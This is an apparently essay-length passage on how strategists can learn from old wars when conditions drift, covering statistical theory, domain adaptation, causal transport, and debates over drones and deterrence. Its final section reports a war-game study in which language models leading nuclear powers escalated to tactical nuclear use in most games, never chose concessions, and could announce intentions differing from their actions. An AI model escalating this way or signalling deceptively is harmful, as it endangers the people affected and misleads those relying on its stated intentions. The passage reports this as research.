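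Old cases count for little under the best weights. If the odds drift by 1 point a year, the weight on a reading falls by 9.5 per cent for each year of its age, so it halves about every seven years. A reading from 50 years ago gets less than 1 per cent of the weight of a new one. Clausewitz's window of 85 years makes sense only if the odds change more slowly than this. An 85-year-old reading would keep at least a tenth of the weight of a new one only if the drift were about 0.27 points a year or less.

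Someone who weights every year equally does worse as the record grows. A plain average of the last 17 years has a typical error of 3.3 points, close to the best possible, while a plain average of the last 100 years has a typical error of 5.8 points. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) describes this trade-off by splitting the error in two. The learning error comes from having too few cases and shrinks as the weights spread over more of them. The drift error comes from using cases whose odds differ from today's, and it usually grows as the weights reach further back. In the example, the two errors are roughly equal under the best weights.

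The outcome of a single war is a much noisier measure of the chance of winning than a yearly summary of 25 raids. Its noise is about 50 points when the true chance is near one half. If one war happens each year and the drift is still 1 point a year, the error in the estimate settles at about 7 points. If one happens every ten years, the error settles at about 12 points just after each war, when it is lowest.

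An analyst also has to find out how fast the odds are drifting. For a long time, the theory assumed a known upper limit on that speed. In that older work, if the odds can change by at most Δ per step and ν measures the complexity of the candidate rules, the best guaranteed error is proportional to (νΔ)<sup>1/3</sup>, so cutting Δ to an eighth only halves that error.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, removed the need to know the limit on drift in advance. Their method compares an estimate from the latest cases with one from twice as many, and keeps doubling the number of cases until the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. They prove that the result is nearly as good as if the analyst had known the drift from the start. This guarantee is modest when cases are few and noisy, because even the best choice of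 how many to use leaves a large error.

### A few fresh cases or many old ones

The error floor is lower if more cases arrive each year. With 100 independent readings a year instead of one, their average has a noise variance of 1. The current year's readings alone would then give an error of 1 point, and the formula shows that adding all earlier history reduces it only to about 0.8.

Those 100 readings have to be independent, though. If they come from one front with the same commanders and the same weather, they may all be wrong in the same direction. A shared error of 5 points in each year's readings would raise the floor back to just over 2.

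At the other extreme, suppose a historian has data on an unlimited number of raids from one year, 50 years ago, and so knows that year's chance exactly. Fifty random steps have a variance of 50, so the old figure is typically about 7 points away from today's. Two fresh readings would be just as accurate. In general, a perfectly measured old figure that is now off by d points is as accurate as r/d² fresh readings.

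In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for learning a probability distribution. If the distribution has changed, an infinite amount of old data is worth only a limited amount of current data. They contrast this with making apple juice, where old apples give less juice but a producer can make up for it by pressing more of them.

They also measured the loss by training versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on Reddit posts from different periods and testing how well each predicted the next word in recent posts. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text were only as useful as 50 megabytes of current text. That rate applies to online writing and to datasets of that size, since they also show that bigger datasets lose a larger share of their value. For some predictions, old data is no use at all. Text from 1900 never mentions an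 iPhone, so more of it would not help a program predict that word, just as more records of medieval sieges would not show what a guided missile can do.

This makes some military questions much easier than others. An army that fires guided shells every day can see its hit rate fall and respond, as Ukraine's did with Excalibur. It would have learned very little from a thousand more firings before the jamming began. A government worried about war between nuclear powers gets hardly any new cases to learn from.

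The amount of drift may also depend on what the learner does. *Learning under Distributional Drift* separates outside change from change caused by the learner's own actions. Opponent adaptation is mostly the second kind, because the more often an enemy faces a method, the faster they learn to counter it. Old records of a rarely used method would therefore make it look more durable than it will be once an army relies on it.

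### After a break

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that discarding all the data from before a break can make forecasts worse. Old cases bias the estimate towards the old odds, but they also help to average out the noise. This benefit can outweigh the bias if the break is small compared with the noise and there are few cases since.

Suppose that four readings have come in since the break, each with the usual noise of 10 points. Using only those four gives an error of 5 points. The table shows what happens when the analyst adds older readings and weights them all equally:

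| Size of the break | 4 new readings only | 4 new and 4 old | 4 new and 100 old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 10 points | 5.0 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| 20 points | 5.0 | 10.6 | 19.3 |

If the break was 5 points, adding four old readings improves the estimate, but adding a hundred removes nearly all of that improvement. If the break was 20 points, adding even one old reading at full weight makes the estimate worse.

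The same arithmetic applies to the rivalries between rising and ruling powers, with 14 cases before 1945 and two since. Each case is a single outcome, so the noise is up to 50 points, and an estimate from two cases has an error of about 35. Adding all 14 old cases at full weight would reduce the error if nuclear weapons had changed the chance of war by less than about 38 points. Adding just one would reduce it if the change was less than about 61 points. These thresholds are rough, because single outcomes are less noisy when war is either very likely or very unlikely. Even so, someone who believes there was a large break in 1945 can have good reason to keep some of the earlier cases.

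This is harder to apply in practice, because the analyst doesn't know the size of the break and often doesn't know its date. Pesaran and Timmermann ran 5,000 simulations of each of several kinds of break. When a large break came after 75 of 100 observations, a standard test placed it at about observation 62 on average. A method that estimates the break and then calculates how much old data to keep generally did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because of errors in the estimated date and size. For small breaks, the best approach was often to average forecasts based on different lengths of history, without estimating the date.

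Their theory also assumes that no new break occurs during the forecast period. An analyst in 1938 with a perfect record of every earlier war would have had no data on the break of 1945.

Old cases can regain their value if old conditions return. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) models a world that keeps switching among a few recurring states. If a learner starts again after every switch, its total error is proportional to the square root of the number of switches. If it recognises each state and reuses the data from that state's earlier appearances, the error is proportional to the square root of the number of states instead. With 100 switches among four states, this cuts the error by a factor of about five.

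But the learner has to judge which old cases match the present state, and will misclassify some. Repeatedly reusing the misclassified cases adds bias, so Gafni and colleagues find that a moderate amount of reuse works best. They also prove that no method can get the full benefit if switches come too often. A strategist who decides that the world is "back in 1910" makes the same kind of match with very few cases to check it against, and nobody has shown that international politics moves between only a handful of such states.

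### A limit on how badly an old rule can do

So far the analyst has wanted a single number. Most lessons are rules that give different answers in different circumstances, such as "attack if the enemy has no reserves, otherwise wait". Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how far a rule learned in one setting can go wrong in another. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their result is

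error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + distance between the settings + λ.

The distance depends on the rules the learner is choosing from. Any two of those rules will disagree in some fraction of cases in the old setting and some fraction in the new one. The distance is the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs of rules. It measures how much the mix of circumstances has changed in ways that affect how often the rules disagree, and an analyst can estimate it without knowing how any of the new cases turned out.

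The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single rule in the set can achieve across the two settings. If λ is large, no rule in the set works well in both, and learning from the old setting alone is unlikely to produce a rule that works in the new one.

Suppose a rule for predicting who wins is wrong in 10 per cent of old wars, and the distance is 15 points. The best shared rule is wrong in 5 per cent of old wars and 10 per cent of new ones, so λ is 15 points. The first rule is then wrong in at most 10 + 15 + 15, or 40, per cent of new wars.

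More historical data helps the analyst find the rule that makes the fewest mistakes about the past, and a better survey of present conditions gives a more exact estimate of the distance. Neither reduces the distance itself or λ, because those depend on how the world has changed and which rules are under consideration. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) labels each part of a related bound, and only the "cost of learning from samples" shrinks as old data accumulate. The other two parts correspond to changes in P(Y|X), which describes what wins in a given situation, and in P(X), which describes how often that situation arises. Choosing from a richer set of rules can lower λ, but it can also raise the distance, and picking the right rule then takes more data.

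The bound is only a ceiling on the error. In the example, a rule with a bound of 40 per cent could be wrong in as few as 5 per cent of new wars. Ben-David and colleagues trained programs to recognise favourable Amazon reviews of one kind of product, then tested them on reviews of clothing. For programs trained on reviews of books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound didn't guarantee that they would do better than a coin toss. The researchers say the bound's values are not meant as estimates of the true error. The bound was still useful as a warning, because programs trained on more distant products made more mistakes.

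They also asked how to mix old and new data. With numbers similar to those in the review experiments, the mix that minimises their bound uses no old data once there are about 3,130 labelled examples from the new setting, even if the old data are unlimited. Strategists have far fewer examples of major wars than that, so they can't rely on new cases alone.

λ is the most awkward term because estimating it requires outcomes from the new setting, to show how the candidate rules perform there. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those outcomes would have little need for the old data. They assumed that λ was small for product reviews, which is plausible because "excellent" is praise for both a kettle and a novel. It's much less obvious that one rule could work for wars both before and after a major change in weapons.

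### When no method is guaranteed to work

Other theorems do establish failure. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) consider a learner who has outcomes from the old setting but none from the new one. They examine three assumptions: the circumstances in the two settings are similar, some rule works well in both, and the same circumstances still lead to the same outcomes. They prove that if either the first or the second assumption is dropped, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed under the remaining two.

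The third assumption, that P(Y|X) has not changed, is not enough by itself because it only helps with circumstances that occurred in the old setting. No war before 1945 had nuclear weapons on both sides, so even if such a war would have turned out the same way in 1910, a forecaster has no earlier cases to learn from.

A common remedy is to give more weight to the old cases that look most like the present. The same paper describes pairs of problems that are indistinguishable in the available data, yet this reweighting greatly improves the result in one and ruins it in the other. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample to another popular remedy, describing cases only by features that look the same in both settings. A rule can use such features, fit the old cases well and still fail in the new setting.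 For instance, if an analyst describes wars only by the relative strength of the two armies, wars from 1850 and 1970 may look alike even though the stronger side won far more often in the earlier period.

These theorems rule out guarantees, but they don't show that old rules usually fail, and extra information can help. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner find that even under strong assumptions, the number of cases a learner needs can grow without limit as the range of possible circumstances grows. They also describe situations in which most of these can be new cases whose outcomes aren't known, so the learner needs only the usual number of old cases. For a strategist, the equivalent of these new cases would be detailed knowledge of today's forces, alliances and supplies, which governments can collect without waiting for a war.

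### What could stand in for the missing data

Brock and Nagler write that prediction is "hopeless without further assumptions" if tomorrow's odds can be completely unrelated to yesterday's. Their theory assumes gradual change or infrequent breaks. A strategist facing a new weapon usually has to make more specific assumptions about cause and effect.

Imagine 40 old sieges. In 30 of them the town ran short of food, and 27 of those towns surrendered. Of the ten well-supplied towns, three surrendered, so the overall rate was 75 per cent. Now suppose that aircraft can bring in food, so only one town in ten runs short. If hunger makes towns surrender and its effect has not changed, the rate should fall to 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 30, or 36 per cent. The old sieges can therefore be used to forecast the surrender rate under conditions in which no siege has yet taken place.

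The forecast depends on the assumed link between hunger and surrender. It uses the kind of reweighting that can go badly wrong, and is reasonable here because of a belief about hunger that comes partly from outside the 40 cases. It also assumes that aircraft change nothing else, although the besieger may have bombers. Four hundred more sieges from the same period would make the figures of 90 and 30 per cent more precise, but they would not show what bombers do.

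Simulation is the other substitute. A computer can simulate a million wars, which makes the sampling error almost zero. But the result is precise only about the simulated world, which is only as realistic as the rules its designers chose. If those rules make a raid 8 points more likely to succeed than it really is, a million runs will still be off by 8 points. By the earlier formula, r/d², those runs are worth 100/64, or about 1.6 real readings.

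How accurate a simulation's rules are likely to be depends on the subject. Engineers can measure a missile's range or a tank's fuel use, so simulations of supply and movement can rest on measured facts. Nobody can test in the same way whether a frightened government will surrender or escalate, and a designer who assumes it will escalate will get a simulation full of escalation. An AI trained in that simulation, however capable, may become very good at exploiting the designer's guesses.

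Designers can reduce this danger by running the simulation under many rules and preferring plans that do well under most of them, though that covers only the rules somebody thought to include. A few real cases are a better check. The average of four new readings, each with noise of 10 points, is typically off by about 5 points, so it would usually reveal a 20-point error in the simulation but probably not a 5-point one.

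## What in strategy stays the same when technology changes?

Strategists with too few recent cases must assume that some causes still have the effects they used to. Scholars have proposed several things that might last, from the motives of rulers to the tactics that keep infantry alive under fire. The most useful proposals include the circumstances in which an action has a certain effect, so a reader can check whether those circumstances still exist.

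### Gray: the same game with new equipment

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the British and American governments, argued as strongly as almost anyone that the nature of war stays the same while its character keeps changing. War's nature is the use of force for political ends against an enemy who fights back. Its character is how a particular age fights, including its weapons, tactics and armies. Replacing cavalry scouts with drones changes the character of war, but a government can still win its battles and fail to turn them into a political settlement, a problem the Romans would have recognised. Thucydides named fear, honour and interest as motives for holding on to an empire, and Gray doubted that modern scholars had explained war noticeably better.

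In *What Should the U.S. Army Learn from History?* (US Army War College Strategic Studies Institute, 2017), Gray advised soldiers to stop claiming historical analogies and look for looser "parallels" instead, because he thought a real analogy needs more detailed evidence than the past usually supplies. His main example of a parallel was that strategists in every culture have had to fit together their ends, ways, means and assumptions. His four conclusions were to behave prudently, to remember the "great stream of time", to remember that war is nearly always a gamble, and to wage it only with strategic sense.

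These lessons are hard to dispute but mostly hard to use, since few governments think they are being imprudent. The warning about gambling is the most informative, because states that started wars after 1900 won fewer than half of them. Gray also pointed out that three of the four greatest books on war are thousands of years old. But readers kept the old books that still made sense to them and forgot the rest, so a few surviving classics are weak evidence that ancient strategy as a whole has lasted.

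Other writers reject continuity for opposite reasons. Kori Schake, introducing a roundtable on Lawrence Freedman's book *The Future of War*, writes that each war between states is "utterly unique", so the sample is never larger than one. Taken literally, this would rule out every base rate for war, though Schake also expects statistical research to improve. In the same roundtable, Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh say that whichever side has significantly superior technology will win. They say the American wars in Korea and Vietnam ended in stalemate because political leaders were unwilling to use everything they had. With that exception, they concede a good deal to Gray, who would have counted political limits on force as part of war's permanent nature.

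### Biddle: hide, spread out and combine arms

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, makes a narrower claim that is easier to test. He argues that the remedy for modern firepower has stayed the same, even though later weapons can kill exposed soldiers from farther away. By 1914, machine guns and artillery could kill almost any group of troops crossing open ground together. Armies learned to use cover, spread out, and move in small groups while other troops fired to keep the enemy's heads down. They combined infantry, armour and artillery so that each protected the others. Defenders learned to hold several positions, one behind another, with reserves at the back.

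*Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* (Biddle, 2022) argues that since at least 1917 the results of land battles have depended heavily on how well each side used these methods. Tank-heavy attacks on deep, prepared defences slowed down and took heavy losses at Kursk in 1943 and in Operation Goodwood in 1944, and Iranian offensives failed to break through Iraqi defences at Basra in 1987. Attackers won quickly in France in 1940, Sinai in 1967 and Kuwait in 1991, where the defences were shallow or badly prepared, or the defenders were unskilled.

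He finds the same contrast in a few months of the war in Ukraine. In 2022 the Russians put their better units into deep positions at Kherson and held Kharkiv with thin lines of weaker troops. Ukraine retook more than 6,000 square kilometres around Kharkiv in less than two weeks, but made little progress at Kherson for over a month. The armies had much the same drones, tanks and guided missiles in both places, so new technology can't explain the difference.

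This is good evidence that methods matter, but it can't show how much technology matters, because technology hardly varied between the two battles. To examine technology's effect, Biddle compares the war in Ukraine with earlier wars in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023). Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half. Germany lost 113 per cent of its starting number in 1943 and 122 per cent in 1944, yet few people concluded that the tank was obsolete. Artillery caused about two casualties per hundred shells in the First World War, three in the Second and eight in Ukraine, which Biddle considers a continuation of a long, steady rise.

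A rate of eight is still nearly three times the figure for the Second World War. But it relies on the Ukrainian defence ministry's estimate of Russian casualties and an assumption that artillery caused 85 per cent of them. If the ministry overstated Russian losses, the true rate was lower, which would support Biddle's argument. The 85 per cent figure, however, soon went out of date. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine's drone units make up 20 per cent of its personnel and now cause over 80 per cent of enemy casualties.

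### The reply from the drone war

Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, thinks this amounts to a revolution, meaning that new technology has made the main ideas behind how armies fight unreliable. Western armies assumed that whoever controlled the sky with crewed aircraft could move freely below. In Ukraine, an army can keep enemy jets away and still face constant attack from small drones flying tens or hundreds of metres above the ground. Ukraine reportedly made and used four million drones in 2025.

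Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, uses two mathematical models to explain how drones are changing war. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, modelled battles in which each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Strength then grows with the square of numbers, so a force twice as large is four times as powerful, and commanders should concentrate their forces. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes later modelled missile salvos, in which a weaker but dispersed fleet can destroy a concentrated one by firing effectively first. Davis thinks cheap drones have created the conditions of Hughes's model on land, so troops must stay dispersed as they approach an objective, gather briefly to take it, and then disperse again. Lanchester's model still applies while they are gathered.

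Biddle could accept much of this, since dispersal is part of his own prescription. The more serious challenge is to combined arms. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study by the London defence institute RUSI, draws on fieldwork in 2025 and reports that the usual version of combined arms no longer works well. Armies used to mass armour, infantry and artillery at one point and surprise the enemy. Now sensors detect the build-up, and the defender can destroy vital equipment, such as mine-clearing vehicles, before it reaches the front. Ukrainian drones systematically hunt Russian forces across a belt about 30 kilometres deep.

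Yet RUSI describes Ukrainian units that have rebuilt combined arms as a slower sequence lasting five to ten days. They first find and destroy the enemy's guns and drone crews, then mine the supply roads. Next they pin the defenders down with drones, artillery and jamming. Infantry advance only after that, preferably with armoured vehicles, which can survive 10 to 15 hits from small drones if modified. Unguided artillery becomes especially valuable at this stage, because the jamming that protects the infantry also interferes with the attackers' own drones.

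Drones have been much worse at taking and keeping ground than at killing. Small Wars Journal's *Drones Are Game-Changing, But They Are Not the Answer* (2025) makes this its central argument, and an article from the Hoover Institution adds that armies still need armour because unprotected infantry can't cross ground covered by machine guns and artillery. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, go further and withdraw their earlier view that drones were a revolution. They argue that drones do so well in Ukraine because Russia can't manoeuvre or control the air, much as medieval cavalry dominated because states had lost the ability to train disciplined infantry. This may be right, but nobody has yet seen a highly skilled army manoeuvre against massed drones.

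Biddle's general principle has lasted better than the drill that armies built on it, but Russia's slow advance in Ukraine is a potential problem for his theory. He expects thin defences without reserves to break quickly, and RUSI describes Ukrainian lines as short of men and increasingly brittle. RUSI attributes the slow advance to badly trained Russian infantry, which would fit his theory, but the belt of drones explains it at least as well. If a well-trained army also failed to break through a thin line covered by drones, the theory would need a large revision.

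### Why states fight at all

Some of the most durable claims about war have little to do with weapons. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when fighting kills people and wastes money the states could have shared.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each. State A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 from fighting. A can expect 60 − 10, or 50, from war, and B can expect 40 − 10, or 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting. Such a range exists whenever war brings losses and the two sides agree about the odds.

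Fearon gave two main reasons why states might still fail to reach a deal. The first is private information: each government knows more about its own strength and resolve than its rival does, and has a reason to exaggerate them. If B wrongly believes that A has only a 30 per cent chance of winning, B expects 60 from war and will offer A no more than 40, which A will refuse. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides want a deal now but one of them will have good reason to break it later.

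New weapons change the 60 and the 10, and may make strength easier or harder to judge. They don't change the reasoning, so it is a good candidate for a structural relation. The reasoning assumes that whoever decides weighs gains against costs for the state. Rulers who profit personally from war don't fit that assumption, and advanced AI might not either.

### When people respond to the rules

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a reliable pattern can fail once people act on it. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, was about economic policy. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be lower in years when inflation was higher, and some economists thought a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation.

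A simple formula shows what goes wrong:

unemployment = 5 − ½ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

1. People expect inflation of 2 per cent, and inflation is 2 per cent. Unemployment is 5 per cent.
2. The government raises inflation to 6 per cent. Wages were set for 2 per cent, so labour is cheap, firms hire, and unemployment falls to 3 per cent.
3. Workers notice that their pay buys less. They come to expect 6 per cent and demand higher wages. Unemployment returns to 5 per cent, and inflation stays at 6.

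The old figures seemed to show that four extra points of inflation would lower unemployment by two points. That was true only while people's expectations stayed the same, and the policy changed them. Lucas's remedy was to model what stays fixed when the rules change, such as what people want and can do, and work out from that how they would behave under the new rules. Workers, for example, cared about what their wages would buy both before and after the policy.

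*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) gives an example from war. Many scholars expect wars to be more common when attacking is easier than defending. Between 1648 and 1789, European wars were frequent but usually indecisive. Armies spent years wearing each other down near the frontiers, and a king who lost might give up a province but would probably keep his throne. The mass armies of the French Revolution and Napoleon then made it possible to destroy an enemy completely.

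Rulers wanted to stay in power before and after 1789. When they might lose their throne by losing a war, they had good reason to start fewer wars. Fearon finds that wars in Europe were less common and on average less bloody from 1815 to 1914 than before the French Revolution, even though attackers had gained an advantage. An analyst who assumed that rulers would go on starting wars as often as before would have forecast a century of conquests.

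His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He judges whether attack was easy by whether wars were short and decisive. But if cautious rulers started only the wars they expected to win quickly, nineteenth-century wars would have been short and decisive even if attacking had become no easier. The great powers also had other reasons for restraint after 1815, including exhaustion and regular diplomatic congresses. The example still shows why forecasters need to know what rulers want as well as what they did.

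### When a finding can travel

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out formally when a causal finding from one setting holds in another, which they call transportability. The finding has to concern what happens when somebody deliberately sets X to a value, written do(X), rather than what tends to happen when X occurs. For example, armies that dig deep defences may also have better troops, so simply comparing armies with deep and shallow defences could attribute some of the effect of skill to depth.

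Take some invented figures for the chance that an attack breaks through, and assume they show the true effect of depth:

| Defence | Attacker controls the air | Attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 80% | 60% |
| Deep | 40% | 10% |

In the old wars, attackers controlled the air 70 per cent of the time. Deep defences therefore cut the average chance of a breakthrough from 74 to 31 per cent. Suppose that in future wars attackers will control the air only 10 per cent of the time. Reweighting the same four figures, as in the siege example, gives 62 per cent against shallow defences and 13 per cent against deep ones. In symbols, with a star for the new setting and z for control of the air,

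P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

To check whether this step is allowed, the analyst draws a diagram of what causes what and marks every variable that may work differently in the new setting. If only control of the air is marked, the formula is correct. If the breakthrough itself is also marked, because drones change what happens even when the defence and control of the air are the same, the old figures aren't enough and the analyst needs new data. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that their procedure finds a valid formula for any diagram that has one.

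Much of the disagreement between Biddle and Zagorodnyuk is about where to put the marks, which the procedure can't settle. Biddle would mark the circumstances, such as how often defenders are deployed in depth and well supplied, while Zagorodnyuk would mark the outcome as well. He would probably also object to the table's columns, since an attacker can now control the upper air without controlling the lower.

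### One lesson put to the test

Stieb objects that lessons tend to be either too specific to transfer, like Frederick's oblique order, or too banal to help, like Gray's advice to be prudent. A fair test of this objection is a lesson that seems to avoid both faults. One candidate is that a state that expects a rival to overtake it quickly has an incentive to attack while it can still win.

Suppose that in the earlier dispute over something worth 100, B is arming, and A's chance of victory will soon fall from 60 to 30 per cent. Fighting now is worth 60 − 10, or 50, to A. Once B has armed, it can expect 70 − 10, or 60, from a war, so it will leave A no more than 40. B can promise today to keep giving A 50, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. Leaving aside what A would receive in the meantime, A does better to fight now, even though neither side has misjudged anything. In this simple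 version, A gains from preventive war whenever the shift in power (30 points here) is bigger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting (20 points).

This explanation is more specific than "beware of rising powers". The danger of war should be greatest before the shift in power, and slow shifts should be safer than fast ones. A way to bind the rising state to its promises would help, but better intelligence about it won't help much, because ignorance isn't the problem. If the rising state can already retaliate with nuclear weapons, the damage from a war would exceed any likely gain. After 1945, the temptation to attack should therefore mostly disappear against states with secure arsenals and be strongest against states that are about to acquire one.

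Some important wars before 1945 fit the idea that a state may attack because it fears falling behind a rival. Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, wanted a war in 1914 before Russia finished rearming, which the Germans expected around 1917. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, it had been cut off from American oil, and new American ships would soon leave its navy far behind. Historians argue about how much these fears mattered, especially in the German case. Britain, however, let the United States overtake it without a war. Graham Allison counted 12 wars in 16 rivalries, but his list can't show whether shifts in power make war more likely, because it has no rivalries without such a shift for comparison.

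After 1945 the targets changed roughly as the theory implies. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The study from the Rising Powers Initiative found the same pattern more generally.

Some attacks that never happened are awkward for this lesson. American officials discussed striking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but the United States did neither. The harm a war would have done can explain the Soviet case, since the war planners of 1948 expected the Soviet army to invade Europe whatever American bombers did. But after a war has failed to break out, it is easy to find reasons why it would have been too harmful. A proper test would estimate the harm beforehand and compare states facing a large, foreseeable loss of power with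 similar states facing none. The lesson would be wrong if the states facing a loss started wars no more often than the others, even when attacking seemed likely to do them little harm.

The evidence so far suggests that this lesson held up better after 1945 than most, because it already included the cost of war as a condition. Stieb's objection is right about lessons that omit their conditions, but it is much weaker against lessons that state them. Even those lessons can only give probabilities, and someone still has to estimate the costs.

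### Checking an analogy before using it

Officials rarely have time to build a model, so *Thinking in Time* (1986), by the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, offers quicker checks. An official first sorts the facts of the present situation into known, unclear and presumed. Then, before discussing what to do, the official writes down how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs.

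American advocates of counter-insurgency often cited Britain's success in Malaya in the 1950s. But Stieb notes that most of the Malayan insurgents came from a Chinese minority whom the British could isolate from the Malay majority. Few other governments have had that advantage. Listing such differences would also have helped President George H. W. Bush in 1990, when he compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler. Both had seized a weaker neighbour, but Iraq was no match for the coalition against it. Stieb thinks the war to free Kuwait was justifiable without the analogy. By using it, Bush led Americans to expect more than the limited war he had in mind, and many were disappointed when Saddam stayed in power.

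Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change a decision. They took the question from Russell Alexander, a doctor on the committee that advised the US government about swine flu in 1976. Officials had the 1918 pandemic in mind and planned to vaccinate the whole country. Alexander asked what evidence would make them stop, and got no proper answer. The epidemic never came. Neustadt and May supported their methods with stories like this one, which are persuasive but don't show that the methods improve decisions.

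The historian Francis Gavin, in *Thinking Historically* (2025), puts less weight on matching cases and more on getting decision-makers into the habit of seeing past choices as they looked to people who didn't know how things would turn out. In earlier work he distinguished vertical history, which follows one issue through time, from horizontal history, which looks at what else the same leaders were dealing with at that moment. Someone who studies only the vertical history of the Cuban missile crisis may conclude that Kennedy was thinking mainly about missiles in Cuba. But Kennedy also feared that the Soviet Union would respond in Berlin to anything he did in the Caribbean.

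## Does advanced AI change strategy more deeply than earlier technologies did?

Gavin's advice to see a past choice as the leader saw it works because the leader was human. A historian who has never held office can still imagine why Kennedy feared for Berlin. Nuclear weapons raised the stakes, but people still made the choices, so lessons about fear, error and bargaining could still apply after 1945. Advanced AI could make some of those choices itself, or shape them so much that the person in charge matters less. Most evidence about how it might choose comes from war games played by language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. These models often choose differently from people, but they also differ from one another, and their behaviour depends heavily on how researchers set up the game.

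### Four kinds of change

AI could alter the payoffs of conflict by changing what weapons and defences can do. It could also alter how fast conditions change, who the actors are, and who makes the decisions.

Every major weapon has changed the payoffs. If AI made it possible to track the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, the chance of retaliation, r in the deterrence inequality, would fall, and an attack that used to be senseless could start to look worthwhile. That would be very dangerous, but a strategist could still use the same inequality with a lower value of r.

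In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real one, believed that if he and his colleagues had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

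Faster change also shortens the shelf life of lessons. In the example of the yearly raids, the true chance of success moved randomly by about 1 point a year. If ten years of change happen in one, the typical yearly move grows to about 3.2 points. The lowest error an analyst can reach rises from 3.1 points to 5.2, and the best weight on an old case halves in just over two years instead of seven. The error rises only because new cases still arrive at the old rate. If raids also came ten times as often, the analyst would be as well informed as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise argue that if everything in history sped up equally, nothing important would change, but that human thought and institutions can't speed up as much as technology.

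AI also makes private companies strategic actors, because they build the leading systems, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. This has a precedent in the English East India Company, which had its own army and conquered much of India. More actors make agreements harder to reach, but the logic of bargaining still applies to a company that weighs gains against losses.

A change of decision-maker is harder to deal with than the other three kinds of change. With those, a strategist can put new facts into an old account of how people choose. If something other than a person chooses, the account itself may be wrong. Fearon shows that two sides who agree about the odds of a costly war can find a deal both prefer to fighting, but a machine might not count dead soldiers as a cost or be good at finding the deal. In a diagram of the kind Pearl and Bareinboim use, the decision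 itself would have to be marked as working differently from before, and records of human decisions would no longer be enough to predict it.

The change may be only partial, at least at first. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a president may still choose from options that a language model drew up, and rely on a model's summary of the enemy's intentions.

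### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and chose an action that didn't have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Some scenarios had a deadline.

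| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Times it reached the level of tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 |

The wins leave out games between copies of the same model, while the last column includes both sides of those games.

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The 95 per cent figure may be slightly too high as a measure of use, because it seems to include every action at or above that level, and some of the higher options are threats.

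All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lower step, which a rule that simulates accidents raised to the maximum. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* uses its title, which accurately reports the result, to show how much this rule affects the headlines.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

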